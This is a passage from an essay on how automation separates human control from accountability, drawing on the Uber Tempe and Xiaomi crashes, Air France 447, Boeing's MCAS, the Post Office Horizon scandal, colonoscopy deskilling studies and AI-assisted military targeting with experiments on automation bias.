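On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system built by Uber was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone at the wheel. The system had been driving for 19 minutes when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road, and kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence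 from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
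| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

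Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever the system detected an emergency, it held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The fastest average takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues is more than three times as long.

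The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg moved. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre also found in track tests that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

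Uber had also removed a safeguard by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB pointed out that the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot hazards or serve as a reminder of the job.

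Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. But the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and video from inside the car showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip. An account in her name was streaming a television programme from 9:16 pm until 9:59 pm, a minute after the crash. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her last glance down lasted from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it.

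Uber prohibited operators from using phones and could dismiss them for it. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. With so few checks, the number who broke the rule may have been much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

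The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg under the streetlights when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact. She could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Because she might have seen Herzberg earlier, the NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice and respond, and concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

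That window is close to the takeover times in the experiments, where participants got a signal to act. An attentive operator in Tempe would have had no signal, but she would already have been watching the road, with her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake as Uber required. She would have had a good chance of saving Herzberg.

### The prosecution of the operator

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. As contributing causes it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine.

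Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The charge, negligent homicide, carries a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes the probation, the offence becomes a misdemeanour.

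Prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that alerted operators and supervisors when someone looked away for several seconds. Vasquez took a plea agreement, so no court weighed her conduct against Uber's design choices at trial.

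### The Xiaomi crash in Tongling

Seven years later, a driver in China responded to a warning almost at once and still crashed. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete divider on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province, killing three university students, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that controls speed and changes lanes on highways. Roadworks had closed part of the road, so traffic had to divert.

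Xiaomi published some of the car's data. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within a second, and the car hit the barrier about three seconds after that, with a last recorded speed of 97 km/h. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports only that she took manual control within three seconds of the warning. Carscoops adds that she steered left and pressed the brake to 31%, then to 38% a second later.

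Her takeover was much faster than the 2.72-second average in the literature, but it left her only about three seconds. That is less than the four-second minimum buffer in the collision experiment and about half the average buffer researchers recommend.

A rough calculation suggests that with a perfect response, she might have stopped in time. At the recorded speeds, the car covered roughly 90 metres after she took over. With the grip that police measured in Tempe, a car travelling at 116 km/h can stop in just under 60 metres if the driver brakes fully at once. She would have had to choose an emergency stop over steering and brake fully within about a second of taking over.

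Some evidence suggests that she had been inattentive earlier. According to Xiaomi's initial report (Fortune, 2025), the feature had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. Drivers can watch the road with their hands off the wheel, so the alerts do not show whether she could have seen the roadworks sooner.

The timeline also comes from the manufacturer. According to Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025), Xiaomi said it had given the data to police on 31 March and had not yet been able to examine the car. The company believed the fire after the crash had probably started in the cabin, not the battery. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, expressed regret and promised to support the families.

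The authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team, as Shen reported for the news site Jiemian. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology directed two measures at manufacturers rather than drivers. In April 2025 it told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do, and in September it published draft mandatory safety requirements for such systems.

### Were the supervisors negligent?

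The case against Vasquez is strong. The programme was streaming before her car reached a public road, so she did not drift into watching it after a long, dull drive. She had trained on a closed course where dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the system driving. Research on vigilance can explain slower reactions and missed signals, but *Mind the road* reported only a slight slowing, which is very different from looking away for a third of a journey.

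Her conduct was also predictable. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber had already caught other operators with phones. Uber's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving a day and required a break only after four and a half hours, far beyond the attention span that Cummings reports. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused Uber of complacency too, for removing the second person because the tests were going well. Being predictable doesn't excuse her conduct, just as it doesn't excuse speeding, but a company that relies on a person as its last safeguard should plan for predictable misconduct.

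The task could not be done well over months of supervision, but it could be done at the moment when Herzberg crossed the road. Avoiding her required looking ahead and braking within a few seconds, which most drivers can do. Staying ready to do so lap after lap is much harder. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so even rare lapses by careful operators would eventually have coincided with a hazard. Vasquez had effective control that night and gave it up by watching her phone, so she was more than a scapegoat. She still fits part of Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, because she alone faced prosecution for a death that Uber's decisions had also helped cause.

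The case against the driver in Tongling is much weaker. She reacted quickly to the warning, so any fault on her part probably came before it. Level 2 rules required her to watch the road throughout, so a manufacturer can argue that the warning was an extra safeguard and that her time to react began when the roadworks came into view. Research on attention suggests that many drivers will start to respond only when the warning sounds. At 116 km/h, the warning left her about a second to take over and about three more to avoid the barrier.

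## Losing the skill and the information needed to intervene

The drivers in Tempe and Tongling needed to brake, which drivers do many times a day. In other jobs, operators have a harder task when a machine fails, because the machine normally does the work and they have had little practice. Others have the skill but do not know what the machine is doing, sometimes because the company that built or bought it never told them. Both groups can be alert and trying hard and still lack effective control.

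### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how operators lose their skill, mainly in industrial plants such as chemical works. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. These tasks are difficult, and operators no longer do the easy ones that used to give them practice.

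Bainbridge's first point is that manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when they take over. They will then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary running did, because they happen when something has already gone wrong.

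Operators need knowledge to diagnose a fault, and they retain it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on being monitored by people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators can't prepare this way before an emergency.

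Even a skilled operator may be unable to check the machine. Companies install computers because computers decide faster than people and consider more factors, so a person cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

She proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that suggestion seems laughable. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general strategies. Where a failure would unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment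 in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies of plant operators, and it gives no measurements of how quickly skill fades.

### Air France Flight 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French accident investigation agency BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

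Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The computers also changed how they translated the pilots' control movements, removing the software protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

A plane stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

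| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The younger copilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | His colleague says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the copilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
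| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2 min 12 s | The copilot lowers the nose and the warning sounds again |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

According to the BEA, the aircraft would practically have kept itself level after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew needed to make only moderate inputs to stop it from rolling. The copilot instead raised the nose sharply while trying to control the roll, and the climb used up the aircraft's speed.

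The warnings then made the stall harder to recognise. The software discarded the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose made the readings valid and set off the warning again. At least twice, the copilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. A guidance display had also reappeared on his screen with a cue to raise the nose.

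The computers had detected that the speed readings were unreliable, but the cockpit's fault display did not show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the crew had to infer the cause. The crew also had no display of the angle of attack. Lack of skill and lack of information therefore both contributed to this accident.

The BEA's findings on skill seem to illustrate Bainbridge's paper. Neither copilot had any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in handling a loss of airspeed there. They had practiced stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the crew apparently had not absorbed them. In the six months before the crash, the younger copilot had logged 368 hours and only 16 landings. Much of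 that time was cruising flight, which the autopilot normally handles, so he had never had a chance to acquire the skill he needed.

Some evidence still counts against the crew. The copilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, yet neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which both had practised in a simulator within the previous six months. The older copilot told his colleague several times to descend, corrections that the BEA judged imprecise but sufficient in the short term. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, stayed close to their flight path and landed safely.

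But the investigators found that some of those crews had failed to apply the procedure and dismissed stall warnings as false. They expected that other crews might ignore a brief warning too. An emergency procedure that trained crews repeatedly fail to use gives an airline little protection, and the safe outcomes may have hidden the problem.

### The criminal case against Airbus and Air France

The BEA does not assign blame, so the French courts had to decide the question of guilt. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but Airbus and Air France stood trial in 2022. The court acquitted them in April 2023. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

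On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, equal to a few minutes of either company's revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

The appeal court's reasoning focused on the information Airbus gave airlines and pilots. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of the faults it found, the Cour d'appel de Paris criticised Airbus's choice of what to show on the fault display. The court thought that a general message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds would have helped the crew react correctly, and that Airbus should have provided one as soon as the first incidents involving all three Pitot probes had occurred. It held that Airbus had negligently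 failed to inform airlines and pilots, and that this had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths. Prosecutors had also accused the companies of poor training and of failing to follow up earlier sensor problems.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The ruling makes more sense as a judgement about accountability than as an account of what caused the crash, since the flight recorders show that the copilot's own inputs put the aircraft into the stall. The companies could have prepared crews for a failure they already knew about, while the crew had about a minute to make sense of it. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling and said it had always been unacceptable to make the pilots alone bear the responsibility.

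The ruling moved the blame to the companies 17 years after the accident, which fits Elish's expectation that moral crumple zones form mainly in the immediate aftermath. The ruling may not stand, because both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objected that the decision contradicts the 2019 dismissal and prosecutors' earlier submissions. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that the appeals could lead to another full trial.

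### Endoscopists with and without AI

Colonoscopies provide better data than a single crash on how much skill people lose when they use automation regularly, because some clinics have used AI on certain days and not on others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer.

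Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

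Before they had the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may find less. The largest drops were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

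The study's doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant. If AI raises detection, as trials generally find, a rate that low could mean that something besides lost skill was reducing detection in the second period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

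A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
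| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference in either group's performance between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. The test was weakest for the inexperienced group, because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye.

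The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill. Under either explanation, an adenoma missed on a day without AI is just as bad for the patient, and the doctor must answer for it.

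### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had not told pilots of the 737 MAX about a system that could force the nose down, so more practice would not have been enough. Two crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings generated extra lift, and the pilot's control column no longer became heavier in the way that certification rules require. Boeing's remedy was software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. One faulty sensor could set it off in the following way:

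1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of the two on any flight.
2. If that vane gave a falsely high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS activated as it would near a stall.
3. It turned the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds, pushing the nose down.
4. The pilots could interrupt it with electric switches on the control column. Pulling the column back, which stopped automatic movements of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, had no effect on MCAS.
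5. Five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the reading was still high.
6. To end the cycle, the pilots had to cut the electric power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches, and then turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

The manual airlines gave their pilots explained none of this. In 2020 the US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to let the company leave MCAS out of the manual. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had promised one airline a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required that training. Pilots moved to the new model after a short computer course.

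Boeing justified the design by assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. That is close to the takeover times in the driving experiments, but a driver who looks up can usually see the hazard, whereas the MAX's pilots had to identify a fault in a system they had never heard of. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement alone. A failed vane also triggered the stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so real crews had much more to interpret.

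The Lion Air crews' ability to control the aircraft depended heavily on working out what was wrong. The Indonesian investigators found that a replacement vane read about 21 degrees too high. The evening before the crash, pilots flying the same aircraft met the same fault, cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling as a passenger, was in the cockpit with them. The crew did not fully record what had happened, so the next crew did not learn of it. The next morning, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who used the trim switches too briefly to keep the nose up. The investigators listed the crew's handling among nine contributing factors, along with the design of MCAS and mistakes in maintenance.

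After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to cut power to the stabiliser if it moved by itself. The Ethiopian crew did so, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position, and the aircraft so fast, that they could not turn the hand wheel. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the wheel harder to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The NTSB and its French counterpart complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The complaint is reasonable, but a crew struggling with a faulty stall warning and a diving aircraft had little attention to spare for the thrust levers.

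Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures. That explanation did not last, because two crews from different airlines had crashed in the same way within five months. In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to defer the prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Forkner was the only individual they prosecuted. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

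The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal. A second deal, in 2025, cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The judge dismissed the case that November, so Boeing was not convicted.

### Horizon and the Post Office

The MAX's pilots could feel the nose going down but did not know why. Similarly, thousands of people who ran British post offices saw shortfalls in their accounts but could not check whether any cash was really missing.

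Most were subpostmasters, self-employed managers who ran a branch under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the manager counted less cash than that, the difference was a shortfall.

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses "caused through [their] own negligence, carelessness or error", and for losses that their assistants caused. It did not oblige them to pay for a computer's mistakes. But the High Court judge Peter Fraser found in March 2019 that, in practice, the Post Office treated every shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt unless the subpostmaster could show otherwise. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon required subpostmasters to declare the cash and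 settle any difference before the branch could continue trading normally. The screen had no option for disputing the figure. Subpostmasters could pay at once or have the Post Office record the sum for later payment, and they could phone a helpline.

Fujitsu held the records that might have cleared the managers. Branches could print some reports but could not examine the underlying data or look for software faults. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In October 2015, a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. This created a £24,000 discrepancy, although no money was missing. Unlike many other managers, she could at least see what had gone wrong.

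To open the next day, managers who could not pay, or did not believe the figures, often signed accounts that they knew did not balance. This gave prosecutors a second charge, false accounting, which was easier to prove than theft. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was investigator, prosecutor and alleged victim. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants could not get the records that might have provided it. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

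Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Fraser ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions but upheld three others because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those cases. Hearing every case would have taken years, so in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions, accepting that it would also clear some guilty people.

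The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published its first volume, on the harm to victims, in July 2025. It reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, six of them former postmasters. At least 59 people had considered suicide, and ten had attempted it. Many others lost their homes or went bankrupt paying money they did not owe. Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original system could make mistakes, yet the organisation kept saying that its data were always accurate.

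Horizon was ordinary software that did not learn, make predictions or decide whom to prosecute. But accountability still separated from control, as it does with more advanced machines. The Post Office accepted Horizon's output as fact and made the branch manager answer for it, though the manager could not see the information that could have shown it was wrong. This can happen even when a machine's makers understand it, unlike Matthias's responsibility gap. Fujitsu's engineers could trace many of Horizon's errors, and the Post Office could have asked them to do so before it took a manager to court.

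## Approving military targets faster than they can be checked

Armed forces now use software that finds possible targets much faster than people can check them. An officer may have minutes or seconds to check a target before approving an air strike, and no court can reverse the result. The Post Office, by contrast, could have spent months checking a branch's accounts before it took the manager to court.

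The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after one month at 13,000. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what it was programmed to do, and that its users may have been unable to keep up.

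### From data to strike

A target that Maven's software detects goes through roughly these steps:

1. Satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents feed data into a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition software searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the software's label.
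4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

People approve at steps 3 and 5, both times on the same screen. A person who relies on that screen sees only what someone has fed into Maven.

The main argument for Maven is that it leaves analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more closely or to strike more targets. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures are about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance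 of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Such an exercise can show that a small team works fast, but not how often it would mistake a civilian building for a military one.

Public evidence on accuracy is limited and discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found an increase in civilian harm during early use of Maven in Somalia and no evidence that AI had reduced harm. US forces also bombed Somalia much more often in those years, after President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase. According to Air Force Times, an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but gave a confidence score of 90%, so an operator who relied on that score would have greatly underestimated the errors.

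Planned strikes on fixed sites go through a longer review, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military leaders. Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's list of "deliberate" targets, which the US has compiled over decades. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. An optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

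### How long it takes to check 1,000 targets

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, approving 1,000 targets would take 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, which is long enough to compare old and new satellite images and search the internet for the site, it would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks.

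The table shows how many reviewers that means if each works 12 hours in every 24 and does nothing else.

| Time per target | Total review time | Reviewers to finish in 24 hours | Reviewers to finish in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 | 84 |

A large military can therefore easily spend half an hour reviewing each target, at least for sites it selected before the war. Even 13,000 targets in a month would need only about 18 full-time reviewers at that rate. But Maven is supposed to make a cell of 20 people sufficient, and that cell has other work to do. A military that cuts its targeting staff because software has made them faster also loses the people who could catch the software's mistakes.

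The calculation is generous in some ways. Adding a second, independent reviewer would double the numbers. Some buildings need days of study, and reviewers cannot spend half an hour on a missile launcher that is about to drive away. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. If commanders judge a targeting cell by how many targets it produces, a reviewer who takes the full 30 minutes will look slow.

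### Experiments on trusting the machine

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine's output. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how readily people do so in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then saw the conclusion of an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

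People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the researchers described the system also made a difference. A short training course could therefore take an officer from mild distrust to overtrust. However, the participants were members of the public, and people have become much more familiar with AI since the study, so a typical officer may now be at a different point on the curve.

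*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. Participants first saw pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. They then briefly saw a series of aerial images, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which made their decisions considerably less accurate.

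It is reasonable to defer to an adviser when your own evidence is a half-remembered image. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot's advice had some basis. The students in Douer and Meyer's study trusted an accurate machine too little, but they learned after every item whether they had been right. People who approve air strikes may not learn for months, if ever, that a target was a civilian, so they have little chance to find out how far to trust the software.

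Rare errors are also hard to see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A list of 1,000 targets may include one school by mistake. Improving the list makes such mistakes rarer, but a reviewer who has just seen hundreds of genuine military sites is then more likely to miss any that remain.

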